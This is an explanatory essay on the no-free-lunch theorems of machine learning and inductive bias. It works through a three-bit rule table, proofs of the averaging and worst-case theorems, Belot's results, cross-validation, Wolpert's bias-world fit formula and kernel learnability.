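# No-free-lunch theorems and the need for priors matched to the world

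## What does learning from examples require besides the examples?

No-free-lunch theorems in machine learning state, roughly, that no method of learning from examples beats any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does well on some problems must do badly on others. In supervised learning, the kind discussed here, a program receives inputs labeled with their correct outputs and returns a rule for getting from inputs to outputs. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the example of CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small color images in ten classes such as airplanes, frogs and trucks. The program is given part of the collection and must then classify images it has not seen. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels can take more than $10^{7000}$ forms, so the examples cover almost none of the images the rule must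 handle.

Neural networks nevertheless do well on such problems. If the theorems are right, the examples alone cannot explain this success. The networks must also have built-in assumptions that happen to suit images, speech, or text.

### A rule on eight inputs

The difficulty appears even in a problem small enough to write out in full. *Learning From Data* (Abu-Mostafa, Magdon-Ismail and Lin, 2012) gives an example in which the inputs are the eight strings of three bits. A rule assigns yes or no to each string, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. The learner sees the answers for five strings and has to supply the other three. The table also shows three rules that a learner might guess.

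| Input | Answer seen | Yes if the number of 1s is odd | Yes if there is exactly one 1 | Yes if the first bit is 1 or the last two differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no | no |
| 001 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 010 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 011 | no | no | no | no |
| 100 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 101 | ? | no | no | yes |
| 110 | ? | no | no | yes |
| 111 | ? | yes | no | yes |

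The *target function* is the true rule from inputs to outputs, which the learner tries to recover. The five answered rows are the *training data*. All three guesses agree with every row of the training data, and so do five other rules, since there are $2^3 = 8$ ways to fill the three open rows. The odd-number rule is usually called parity, and I will use that name because the rule comes up often.

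The answered rows do not logically determine the open ones. David Hume, in *Of the inference from the impression to the idea*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), made the same point about experience in general. He argued that we cannot prove that cases we have not met resemble the cases we have. A demonstrative argument, whose conclusion nobody can deny without contradiction, cannot prove it, because we can conceive of a change in the course of nature. An argument from experience cannot prove it either, because every such argument already presumes the resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs the argument with Hume's own example: all bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, but we can suppose without contradiction that the next piece will not. Scholars still dispute whether Hume meant that such inferences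 lack justification or only that reasoning does not produce them, and philosophers have offered many replies to him, but the point about the table depends only on his claim that logic cannot establish the resemblance.

Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical treatment of learning from examples, assumes that there is a *data distribution*, the probabilities with which the world produces inputs and outputs, and that every example, old or new, is drawn independently from it (i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed). This is part of what Hume said nobody could prove. Sterkenburg and colleagues call it a substantial "uniformity of nature" assumption, though it doesn't restrict what the probabilities are.

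The assumption does buy something. Fix a single rule before looking at any data, and count how often it errs on $N$ random examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which Abu-Mostafa and colleagues apply here, limits the probability that the observed error rate $\nu$ strays from the true error rate $\mu$ by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$:

$$P(|\nu - \mu| > \epsilon) \le 2e^{-2\epsilon^2 N}.$$

With 1,000 examples and a tolerance of five percentage points, the limit is about 1.3 percent for any rule and any distribution. Opinion polls work for the same reason. The limit only helps estimate how often the rule errs. It does not fill in any open row or make the error rate low. It also fails for a rule chosen after looking at the data, which is how a learner chooses. If the learner chooses among $M$ rules, a crude repair is to multiply the right-hand side by $M$.

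Suppose the target function is parity, the learner returns the rule in the last column, and all eight inputs are equally likely. The training error is zero. The *true risk*, the learned function's expected error on new data from the same distribution, is 2/8, or 25 percent, because the rule is wrong on 101 and 110. The *generalization gap*, the difference between true risk and training error, is therefore 25 percentage points. The *off-training-set error*, which counts only inputs absent from the training data, is 2/3.

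Now let the three open rows turn up in only one draw out of a hundred, still equally often among themselves. The true risk drops below one percent, while the off-training-set error stays at 2/3. So where inputs recur, a program that merely memorizes can have an excellent true risk. Photographs practically never recur pixel for pixel, and for them the two numbers nearly coincide. (If the world is noisy, so that one input sometimes comes with different outputs, even the best possible rule has a true risk above zero.)

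### Inductive bias

To do better than chance on an open row, a learner needs some basis for its answer beyond the data. Mitchell (1980), in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, called this bias and defined it as any basis for choosing one generalization over another "other than strict consistency with the ...", a definition that Gordon and desJardins later quoted and broadened. He argued that a learner without bias can only repeat its data. In the table, such a learner keeps every rule that agrees with the data and has no basis for preferring any of them. The remaining rules all agree on an answered row, so the learner can return that answer. On an open row they split evenly, so it has no reason to choose one answer over the other.

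*Limitations*, a section of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates the point by counting the bits an unbiased learner must store. With $m$ yes/no features there are $2^m$ possible inputs, and the learner keeps one bit for each. Each distinct example sets only one bit, so with 30 features, a million distinct examples would leave 99.9 percent of the bits blank. In lecture slides on learning theory, Ben-David (2024) attributes to the naive user the view that one can hand over the data, run the machine and get meaningful insight back.

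*Inductive bias* is the current term for whatever makes a learner prefer one guess over another when both fit the training data equally well. One form is a restriction on the *model class*, the set of functions the learner may choose from. Linear rules, for example, give each bit a weight, add up the weights of the bits that are 1, and answer yes if the total exceeds a threshold. A linear rule can get at most four of the five training rows right. Getting 001 and 010 right requires each of the last two weights to exceed the threshold, and getting 000 right requires the threshold to be at least zero. The sum of the two weights then also exceeds the threshold, so the rule wrongly answers yes for 011.

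Utgoff and Mitchell (1982), in *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, worried that a program with a fixed, inappropriate language for concepts may be unable to describe the right concept, and so unable to learn it. Statisticians say that such a model class *underfits*. A very rich class has the opposite problem, *overfitting*. It contains so many functions that some will match the training data by accident and then fail on new data. According to Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, it seems that one can provably prevent either problem, but not both. A small class keeps training error and true risk close together, but it doesn't guarantee that either is low, since that depends on whether the class contains a good approximation to the target function.

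Bias can also take the form of a ranking within the model class, and the usual advice is to rank simpler functions higher. But which functions are simpler depends on how the inputs are described. *Limitations* re-describes the three-bit inputs. Call the bits $x$, $y$ and $z$, and let the exclusive-or of several bits be 1 when an odd number of them are 1. Then define a new bit $a$ as the exclusive-or of all three, $b$ as that of $x$ and $y$, and $c$ as that of $y$ and $z$. Parity, which is awkward to express in the old bits and impossible to express with a linear rule over them, is now just $a$. The old bits aren't simpler in any absolute sense, because $y$ is the exclusive-or of $a$, $b$ and $c$, which looks as complicated in the new bits as parity did in the old ones. A preference for simple rules therefore becomes a definite bias only after somebody has decided how to write the inputs down.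 That decision comes very early. In *Understanding Machine Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) teach the subject with a learner that predicts which papayas are tasty from features like color and softness, and whoever picked those features had already guessed that they are related to taste.

A *prior* is an inductive bias written as probabilities over possible target functions before any data are seen. Suppose a prior gives parity a probability of 0.10, gives 0.01 to each of the other seven rules that fit the five answers, and spreads the remaining 0.83 over the 248 rules that do not fit. The training data rule out those 248. The remaining eight rules had a total probability of 0.17, so the probability of parity rises to 0.10/0.17, or about 59 percent. Parity and three of the other remaining rules answer no for 101, so the probability of no is 0.13/0.17, or about 76 percent. If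 all 256 rules had started out equally probable, it would be 50 percent, and the data would not have helped predict this row.

Bayesians write down their bias in advance. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that other statisticians introduce theirs piecemeal, through each hypothesis they think is worth testing.

### What training a neural network does

The bias of a neural network is much harder to identify. A network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called *weights*, and is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed curve to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The last layer gives the answer. Each setting of the weights yields one function, and the model class is the set of all such functions. For the three-bit problem, a network with eight inner units has 41 weights, counting one adjustable offset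 per unit. It can express all 256 rules because it has one inner unit for each of the eight possible inputs.

Training is the search for a good setting. The program begins with random weights, which is what *random initialization* means. It then computes the *loss* $L$, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on the training data. The gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in weight space in which the loss rises fastest, so the program takes a small step the opposite way:

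$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \, \nabla L(w_t),$$

where $w_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times, usually with a fresh handful of examples at each step in place of the whole training set. That version is *stochastic gradient descent*. Seung and colleagues (1992) already described optimizing a cost function of this sort as the most widely used way to train a network. They also distinguished the question of whether any weights perform the task from the question of whether one can find them with a reasonable amount of time, computation and data.

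Suitable weights certainly exist for the eight-unit network. But the loss depends only on the five answered rows, so all eight rules that fit those rows can bring it equally low. If training succeeds, the network computes one of the eight. Which one depends on the random starting weights, the arrangement of the units, the size of the steps and the order of the examples. These details are therefore part of the network's inductive bias, although nobody wrote them down as a belief about three-bit rules. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that the search may reach only part of the nominal model class, which can make the class effectively smaller.

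### Three things to predict

Somebody about to train such a network might want to know which function the training procedure will produce, such as parity or the rule in the last column of the table. They might also want to know how well that function will do on new data, or which training procedure to choose. These questions are easy to confuse, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not apply to all of them in the same way.

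Two worlds can supply the same five answers even though the target function is parity in one and the last-column rule in the other. A training program run in both worlds with the same random numbers receives identical inputs, so it produces the same network. If that network computes parity, it gets all three open rows right in the parity world but two of them wrong in the other. Its accuracy on those rows therefore depends on a fact about the world that the training data do not contain. The best choice of training procedure depends on the same fact, because a procedure that learns parity is a good choice only in the parity world. The no-free-lunch theorems apply directly to both the accuracy of the learned function and the choice of procedure.

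Ebtekar and colleagues reach a similar division using a list of practical roles for a theory of generalization, taken from Kawaguchi and colleagues. Such a theory might guarantee low risk, guarantee a small generalization gap, or help people select a model. The list does not include predicting which function training will produce. Ebtekar and colleagues write that the theorems appear to undermine the guarantee of low risk and the help with model selection, but that a small gap can still be guaranteed for small model classes.

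It is much less clear whether the theorems also limit that prediction. The training data, the code and the random numbers determine the final weights, so one could find them by running the program, without knowing the open rows of the table. But people usually want a forecast that takes less computation than the training run, and sometimes they want it before anyone has collected the training data. In that case the forecaster also has to know something about the data that will be collected, which looks like another inference from seen cases to unseen ones. However, the relevant facts may already be in existing datasets, in which case the forecaster lacks only the calculation.

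## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

In the three-bit table, five rows have answers and three (101, 110 and 111) are open. There are eight possible sets of true answers for the open rows. A learner that has settled on parity guesses no, no, yes for these rows, while one that has settled on the rule in the last column guesses yes for all three. The table below gives the number of wrong guesses each learner makes in each of the eight cases.

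| True answers for 101, 110, 111 | Errors if the guess is no, no, yes | Errors if the guess is yes, yes, yes |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1 | 3 |
| no, no, yes | 0 | 2 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 2 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 3 | 1 |
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 0 |

Each column of errors adds up to 12, so each learner is wrong on an average of 1.5 of the three rows, an off-training-set error of 1/2. The other six possible guesses have the same average error. Each open row has the answer yes in four of the eight cases and no in the other four, so any guess for that row is wrong half the time. Flipping a coin for each row would do equally well. Every guess also has the same spread of errors, with no errors in one case, one error in three cases, two in three and three in one.

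Studying the training data more carefully can't improve the average, because the data are identical in all eight cases. Feedback between guesses doesn't help either. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone who predicts each morning whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty, based on how it tasted on earlier days. Three days have eight possible histories. A method needs a guess for each of seven possible pasts (nothing yet, one day's result, or two days' results), so there are $2^7 = 128$ methods. Each method makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. This is true of both the method that predicts more of the same and the method that always predicts a change.

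Off-training-set error also averages 1/2 over all 256 rules, because it averages 1/2 for each of the 32 ways to answer the five training rows. Learners can still differ in average true risk, which also counts errors on the training inputs. If all eight inputs are equally likely, a learner that reproduces the answers it has seen has an average true risk of 3/16, while one that reverses them has 13/16.

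### The general form

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the general theorem in the 1990s. Schaffer (1994) called it a conservation law for generalization performance, and Wolpert (1996) credited the name "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. In the version that Sterkenburg and Grünwald give, the same input may come with different outputs, so a problem is a whole data distribution $D$. There are $n$ possible inputs and two possible outputs. The learner $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $N$ examples, with $N < n$, and $L_{D\setminus S}$ stands for the off-training-set error. If $U$ weights all data distributions equally, then for every learner

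$$\mathbb{E}_{D\sim U,\; S\sim D^N}\big[L_{D\setminus S}(A(S))\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Wolpert and Schaffer assumed less than this. They allowed any probabilities for the inputs and averaged only over the possible relationships between inputs and outputs. The theorem does depend on how errors are scored. Here a wrong answer counts as 1 and a right answer as 0. If the outputs were the whole numbers from 0 to 18 and the error were the squared distance from the truth, always guessing 9 would give an average error of 30, and always guessing 0 would give 111. Wolpert and others also derived no-free-lunch theorems for mathematical optimization, the search for the input at which a function takes its best value.

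For noiseless problems, Ebtekar and colleagues prove the result by counting alone, for any number of possible outputs. Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner knows the outputs for $N$ inputs. Each of the other $n-N$ inputs can have any of the $k$ outputs, so $k^{n-N}$ functions agree with the data. Fixing the output for one unseen input leaves $k^{n-N-1}$ functions, whichever output is chosen. Each output is therefore correct for a fraction $1/k$ of the functions that agree with the data. In the three-bit table, eight functions agree with the data, and for any open row, four of them give each answer. With ten image classes, any label for an unseen image is wrong for nine tenths of the functions that agree with the data.

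Testing guesses on held-out inputs before relying on them doesn't help predict the remaining inputs, because the held-out inputs only serve as more training data. Ebtekar and colleagues consider a statistician who draws functions at random from those that agree with the training data, and tries each on some held-out inputs until one passes. That function is right on the held-out inputs, but its values elsewhere are as random as before. For example, if the held-out row in the table is 101, four functions pass, and they split evenly on 110 and again on 111.

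### A bad problem for every learner

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove a different kind of theorem, one that doesn't involve an average. In *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning*, Hirata (2026) writes out their proof in a form that a computer can check. For any learner and any number of examples $N$ less than half the number of possible inputs, there is a data distribution for which some rule makes no errors, yet with probability at least 1/7 the learner returns a function whose true risk is more than 1/8.

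To prove it, we choose $2N$ inputs and consider all $2^{2N}$ ways of assigning yes or no to them. Each assignment defines a problem in which the $2N$ inputs are equally likely and have the assigned answers, so the assignment itself is a rule that makes no errors. A sample of $N$ examples contains at most $N$ different inputs, so at least $N$ of the $2N$ inputs remain unseen.

For any unseen input, we can pair each assignment with the one that differs from it only on that input. Both produce the same training data, so the learner returns the same function for both and is wrong on that input for exactly one of them. Averaged over all assignments, the learner is therefore wrong on each unseen input half the time. At least half of the inputs are unseen, so its average true risk is at least $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$. This holds whichever inputs the sample contains, so the expected true risk is at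 least 1/4 for at least one assignment.

With that assignment fixed, the true risk still varies with the sample but cannot exceed 1. If $p$ is the probability that the risk exceeds 1/8, the expected risk is at most $p + (1-p)/8$. The expected risk can therefore reach 1/4 only if $p$ is at least 1/7.

The constants are small because the proof uses only $2N$ inputs. With $100N$ inputs, at least 99 percent would be unseen, and the same argument would give an expected error of at least 0.495. *No free lunch theorems*, an online explainer, has a version in which the expected error comes as close to 1/2 as one likes. The lower limit also rises with the number of possible answers. *Overfitting has a limitation* (Suzuki and Wang, 2025) shows that with $k$ answers and at least $2N$ inputs, the expected error is at least $(k-1)/2k$, which is 1/4 for two answers and 0.45 for ten.

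The theorem doesn't apply to the three-bit table, because the five answers cover more than half of the eight inputs. It does apply to the small color images of CIFAR-10, since no training set will ever include anywhere near half of the possible images.

The averaging theorem shows that all learners perform equally well on average, but only if all target functions count equally. The worst-case theorem does not depend on such weights, because its proof averages over assignments only to show that a bad one exists. But it does not compare learners, since the bad problem is bad for one particular learner and may be easy for another. For example, a program that ignores its data and always returns the bad assignment makes no errors on that problem. The theorem also does not show how often a learner will meet a problem that is bad for it.

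### Two small classes that fit the same points

The usual advice for avoiding overfitting is to choose from a small model class. Ebtekar and colleagues show that this advice gives little guidance, using an example in arithmetic modulo 19. This arithmetic uses only the numbers 0 to 18, and counting returns to 0 after 18. The target function $f^*$ maps each of these numbers to a number in the same range. The learner knows that $f^*(4)=4$, $f^*(8)=8$ and $f^*(11)=11$, and has to predict $f^*(0)$. By the counting argument, $19^{16}$ functions (about 288 quintillion) agree with the three known values, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of $f^*(0)$.

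Most people would guess $f_1(x) = x$, which gives 0. But the following function also agrees with the data:

$$f_2(x) = (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) + x.$$

Because 19 is prime, the product is zero only at 4, 8 and 11. So $f_1$ and $f_2$ agree on the three known inputs and disagree on the other sixteen. Expanding $f_2$ and reducing it modulo 19 gives $x^3 - 4x^2 - 6x + 9$, which equals 9 when $x = 0$.

The class of all polynomials of degree three or less has $19^4 = 130{,}321$ members. Of these, 19 pass through the three known points, and they predict each possible value of $f^*(0)$ once, so restricting the choice to this class doesn't help with that prediction. The class of straight lines, $a_1x + a_0$, has only 361 members, and $f_1$ is the only one that passes through the three points. This agreement is some evidence in favor of $f_1$. If the three answers had been random, the chance that some line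 would pass through them all would have been 1 in 19, whereas the larger class always contains a polynomial that does. A small class limits overfitting because it can match few data sets by accident.

The class of functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$ also has 361 members. Only $f_2$ passes through the known points, and the chance that some member of the class would match random answers is again 1 in 19. If the target function is $f_1$, the straight lines do well, and for most samples of three or more points no cubic in this class fits even the training data. If the target function is $f_2$, the straight lines underfit instead.

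The second class is rigged. Ebtekar and colleagues took its leading terms from $f_2$, which they had built from the known answers, and the statistical guarantee for small classes applies only to a class chosen before anyone looks at the data. But if somebody had written down the same class beforehand, they would have had exactly the same guarantee as for the straight lines.

Learning theory gives a reason to use a small class of functions but no way to choose which one, and calling the straight lines simpler doesn't settle the choice either. If we record each output as its difference from $x^3 - 4x^2$, the functions in the second class become straight lines and the straight lines become cubics, much as parity and the single bits changed places when *Limitations* re-described the three-bit inputs. Low degree is also an unreliable guide to simplicity. Ebtekar and colleagues mention the function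 that returns 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for all others, which is easy to describe but which low-degree polynomials match very badly.

### Does anybody believe in the uniform average?

The obvious objection to the averaging theorem is that rules in the real world are not drawn uniformly at random. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the uniform distribution over problems unmotivated, and argue that choosing it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Drawing a rule uniformly from all possible yes/no rules is the same as flipping a fair coin separately for each input, so knowing the answers for some inputs doesn't help any learner predict the answers for others.

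The assumption is also more extreme than it looks. Suppose a learner has made guesses for 10,000 unseen inputs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the fraction of rules for which at least 55 percent of those guesses are right is less than $10^{-21}$. So the uniform average is almost entirely over worlds in which the learner does about as well as chance. Equal weights are also a prior, even if someone defends them as the fair choice for a person who knows nothing. Under this prior, data never help with unseen inputs, as in the three-bit problem.

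I think the objection succeeds against the claim that all learning methods are equally good, which was Wolpert's reading of his results. It doesn't affect Sterkenburg and Grünwald's more modest conclusion that no method working from data alone succeeds on every problem, so each must have an inductive bias. The worst-case theorem supports that conclusion without averaging.

*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) goes further and shows, again without taking an average, that failure is in a certain sense far more common than success. Belot's learners watch an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and predict each bit before it appears. A method succeeds on a sequence if all its predictions are right from some point on. For example, always predicting 1 succeeds on exactly those sequences that contain only 1s from some point on.

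Every method succeeds on only countably many sequences, meaning that a numbered list could include them all. Once a method stops making errors, its own predictions determine the rest of the sequence. The finite string before that point is therefore enough to reconstruct the whole sequence, and there are only countably many finite strings. But infinite sequences are uncountable, since no numbered list can include them all, so each method fails on uncountably many of them.

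Under this strict standard, a method fails if it keeps making errors, however rare they become. Belot also considers a looser standard that allows endless errors as long as their share of the predictions shrinks to zero. Always predicting 1 then succeeds on uncountably many sequences, including every sequence that has arbitrary bits at positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and 1s everywhere else. Counting sequences no longer distinguishes the method's successes from its failures, so Belot turns to topology, where mathematicians call certain sets *meagre* and regard their members as extremely rare.

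Meagre sets can be described by a game in which two players build an infinite sequence by taking turns to add a finite string of bits, of any length. The first player wins if the sequence belongs to a given set, and otherwise the second player wins. The set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy that always wins. If the set consists of the sequences on which a prediction method succeeds, the second player can win by doubling the length of the sequence on each turn with bits that contradict the method's predictions. At least half of all predictions so far are then wrong at the end of each of these turns, so the share of errors does not tend to zero. Belot proves similar results for methods that give probabilities for the next bit, and for the case in which computer programs both make the predictions and generate the sequences.

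Belot shows that some methods are strictly better than others, though none is best. Given any method, he constructs another that succeeds on every sequence the first does, and on any chosen list of further sequences. The new method alternates between the old method and the list, switching whenever it makes an error. Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite bit and succeeds on none of the same sequences.

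A meagre set is not necessarily improbable. Belot relies on a classical result that every probability distribution over endless sequences gives probability 1 to some meagre set. A method that succeeds only on a meagre set might therefore always succeed in practice, if the world's sequences all come from that set. In a world that produced only 1s, always predicting 1 would never fail. Belot's theorems avoid the uniform average, but they still measure success against all possible sequences, and knowing which of these matter requires information about the actual world.

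### Uneven inputs

Another objection concerns the inputs. The bad problem in the worst-case theorem makes its $2N$ inputs equally likely, and real inputs are nothing like that. Some sentences turn up constantly and most possible strings of letters never do. Suzuki and Wang ask whether the theorem survives if one knows that the input distribution $Q$ is uneven. They measure unevenness by the Rényi entropy,

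$$H_\alpha(Q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\ln \sum_x Q(x)^\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ controls how much the rare inputs count. (At $\alpha = 1$, where the formula breaks down, its limit is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory.) The exponential of the entropy works as an effective number of inputs. It is $n$ when $n$ inputs are equally likely, and 1 when only one input ever occurs. In the earlier variant of the three-bit problem, where the three open rows turn up in one draw out of a hundred, the effective number at $\alpha = 1$ is about 5.3 instead of 8.

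Suzuki and Wang prove that, for a deterministic training method that ignores the order of the examples, the generalization gap becomes small once the number of examples is large enough compared with the effective number of inputs, however large the model class is. They then show that a learner cannot in general succeed with many fewer examples. Even if the effective number of inputs is guaranteed to be at most $2n_0$, for any learner with $n_0$ examples or fewer there is a noiseless problem within the guarantee on which the true risk is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

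In their short proof, Suzuki and Wang make $2n_0$ inputs equally likely, give every other input probability zero, and apply the old theorem to those $2n_0$ inputs. The bad distribution is uneven only in that it leaves out most of the domain. The proof shows that a limit on the entropy does not rule out bad problems, but not that learning is hard under every uneven distribution, or under the one that produces photographs. It is also hard to find out how much data their bound would require for photographs because, as they acknowledge, estimating the entropy reliably takes at least as much data as successful learning does.

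An uneven input distribution also doesn't refute the averaging theorem, because Wolpert and Schaffer already allowed for any distribution. A learner can use the input distribution to predict where its errors will matter most, but not to predict the outputs for inputs it has never seen.

### Cross-validation

Every learning method in use would fail on some problems, but none of these theorems gives a reason to think that its users face such problems. The theorems would imply that all methods do equally well on real problems only if real problems were spread evenly over all possible target functions. If some target functions turn up more often than others, a method biased toward the more frequent ones will do better than a method that is not.

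The same goes for *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between methods. In its simplest form, it sets aside part of the data, trains each candidate on the rest, and keeps the candidate with the lowest error on the part set aside. Wolpert compared it with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the candidate with the highest error, and concluded that neither is better justified. Sterkenburg and Grünwald disagree. In their view, the averaging theorem treats a learning method as taking in only data, whereas cross-validation also takes in a set of candidates that somebody has chosen. We can only expect it to do well relative to those candidates, and learning theory shows that it does.

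Suppose cross-validation chooses among ten candidates using 1,000 held-out examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that any of the ten measured error rates is off by more than five percentage points is at most 13.5 percent. If none is off by more than that, the chosen candidate's true error rate is within ten points of the best of the ten. This guarantee holds for every data distribution, and anti-cross-validation has no such guarantee. This doesn't contradict the averaging theorem, because in nearly all the worlds in the uniform average, every candidate is wrong about half the time, so the choice among them hardly matters.

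In the arithmetic example, one more answer would be enough to choose between the two small classes. If $f^*(0) = 0$, then $f_2$ would be wrong and $f_1$ would still fit. But $19^{15}$ functions would agree with all four answers, and cross-validation can only compare those that somebody has proposed.

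## How does the fit between a learner's bias and the data determine its error?

The averaging theorem applies to a world in which all target functions are equally likely, but it follows from a formula that applies to any world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) writes a learner's expected performance as the inner product of two lists, each with one number for every possible target function. The inner product is found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. One list depends only on the learner, and the other only on the world.

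Consider again the three-bit table and a learner that settles on parity. Its list is the column of errors for the eight possible sets of true answers: 1, 0, 2, 1, 2, 1, 3 and 2. The world's list contains the probability of each of the eight target functions, given the training data. Suppose parity has a probability of 10/17 and the others have 1/17 each, as in the earlier example of a prior. The zero in the learner's list then multiplies the large probability, and the other errors, which add up to 12, multiply the small ones. The expected number of wrong answers is 12/17, or about 0.71 in three rows, an off-training-set error of 24 percent. In symbols,

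$$\mathbb{E}[\text{error} \mid d] = \sum_f P(f \mid d)\, e_A(f),$$

where $d$ is the training data, $P(f \mid d)$ is the probability that the target function is $f$, and $e_A(f)$ is the error of learner $A$ when it is. The same calculation for other worlds, and for a learner that settles on the rule in the last column, gives these errors:

| Target function with probability 10/17 | Learner that settles on parity | Learner that settles on the last-column rule |
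|---|---|---|
| Parity | 24% | 59% |
| Last-column rule | 59% | 24% |
| None (all eight equally likely) | 50% | 50% |

A learner's error depends on the fit between its bias and the world, meaning how much weight the bias gives to the target functions that actually occur in the world. The parity learner's list is the same in all three rows, so knowing the list is not enough to predict its error. Knowing the world is not enough either, because two learners in the same world can have errors of 24 and 59 percent.

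Wolpert stresses that an uneven world does not by itself justify any one method. The world in the second row is as uneven as the one in the first, but the parity learner does worse than a coin flip there. If each of the eight functions is made the likely one in turn, the parity learner's average error is again 50 percent. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) states the general result loosely as the claim that, for any two methods, as many priors favor one as favor the other.

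People rarely write down the world's list. Wolpert's example is the traveling salesman problem, the search for the shortest route through a set of cities. Thousands of person-years of research have presumably produced algorithms that suit the instances researchers care about, although nobody has stated the distribution of those instances. Nobody could write out either list for small color images in ten classes, because each would have more than $10^{10^{7000}}$ entries. The formula shows what determines the error, but calculating the error requires a learner with a simpler structure.

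### Patterns in kernel regression

*Kernel regression* is such a learner. It predicts numbers, and we score it by the squared difference between prediction and truth. A *kernel* $K(x,x')$ measures how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input $x$ is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training inputs,

$$\hat f(x) = \sum_j a_j K(x, x_j),$$

with weights $a_j$ that make the predictions match the training data. A *ridge penalty* $\delta$ allows some mismatch in exchange for smaller weights. With no penalty, the learned function passes through every training point exactly. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, study the method partly because, under certain conditions, training an extremely wide neural network amounts to kernel regression.

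The kernel carries the inductive bias, and its *eigenfunctions* show what that bias is. These are patterns $\phi_i$ over the inputs that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,\phi_i(x')\big] = \lambda_i\,\phi_i(x).$$

The left-hand side replaces the pattern's value at $x$ with an average of its values everywhere, weighted by similarity to $x$. For an eigenfunction, this averaging only rescales the pattern by a factor $\lambda_i$, called its *eigenvalue*. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (Simon, Dickens and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of ten points around a circle, with a kernel that doesn't change when the circle turns, so the patterns are waves. If similarity falls off with distance, averaging barely shrinks a slow wave, because neighboring points have similar values, but it largely cancels the ups and downs of a fast wave. Slow waves therefore have large eigenvalues, and the method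 learns them from fewer examples.

Any target function is a weighted sum of these patterns, $f = \sum_i v_i\phi_i$. If each pattern has a mean square of 1, the mean square of the target is $\sum_i v_i^2$, and pattern $i$ contributes $v_i^2$ to it.

Simon and colleagues define the *learnability* of a target of unit size as the average over inputs of the product of the target and the learned function. For an eigenfunction it runs from 0, when the method has learned nothing of it, to 1, when it has learned all of it. With $N$ training examples, the learnability of pattern $i$ is approximately

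$$L_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \kappa}, \qquad \text{where } \kappa \text{ solves } \sum_i L_i + \frac{\delta}{\kappa} = N.$$

The number $\kappa$ acts as a soft threshold. The learner almost fully learns patterns with eigenvalues far above $\kappa$ and hardly learns those with eigenvalues far below it. Each additional example lowers $\kappa$.

With no ridge penalty, the learnabilities add up to exactly $N$. A better kernel can't increase this total. Raising one eigenvalue raises the learnability of that pattern at the expense of the others. Simon and colleagues prove that the sum is $N$ for every training set and for any complete set of mutually orthogonal patterns, not only the kernel's own eigenfunctions. (Two patterns are orthogonal if their product averages to zero over the inputs.)

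An example with 100 equally likely inputs, and so 100 patterns, shows why. On a training input, the learned function equals the target, so each training input contributes exactly 1 to the total when summed over the patterns. On an unseen input, the learned value is a combination of the target's values at other inputs. Across a complete set of orthogonal patterns, values at different inputs are uncorrelated, so the contributions of an unseen input cancel. The no-free-lunch theorem relies on the same cancellation but averages over all possible functions, while this result needs only the 100 patterns. Simon and colleagues therefore call their result a stronger version of the theorem.

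They use it to show how hard parity is to learn with any kernel that depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. If each bit is written as $-1$ or $+1$, the patterns are the parities of all subsets of the bits. When the number of bits $d$ is odd, the parity of all $d$ bits has the lowest learnability among the $2^{d-1}$ patterns that involve an odd number of bits. These learnabilities total at most $N$, so the lowest is at most $N/2^{d-1}$, and the expected squared error is at least $(1 - N/2^{d-1})^2$. Always answering 0 would give an error of 1. With 31 bits, reducing the error to 0.25 takes at least 537 million examples, a quarter of all possible inputs. But if somebody had re-described the inputs so that one bit recorded the parity, the same target would be among the most learnable of these patterns.

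### From learnability to error

The expected squared error on new data follows from the learnabilities:

$$E = \frac{N}{N - \sum_j L_j^2}\Big(\sum_i (1-L_i)^2\, v_i^2 + \epsilon^2\Big).$$

Here $\epsilon^2$ is the variance of any noise in the outputs. Simon and colleagues call the factor in front the overfitting coefficient. It is always greater than 1, and it is largest when the kernel concentrates its $N$ units of learnability on only about $N$ patterns. Noise has the same effect as a part of the target with zero learnability.

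Unlike the rule about the sum, this formula has no rigorous derivation. Simon and colleagues derive it by treating the values of the patterns as independent Gaussian random numbers, then check the formula against experiments. Canatar and colleagues had already obtained an equivalent formula with a method from statistical physics and found that it closely predicts learning curves on real images.

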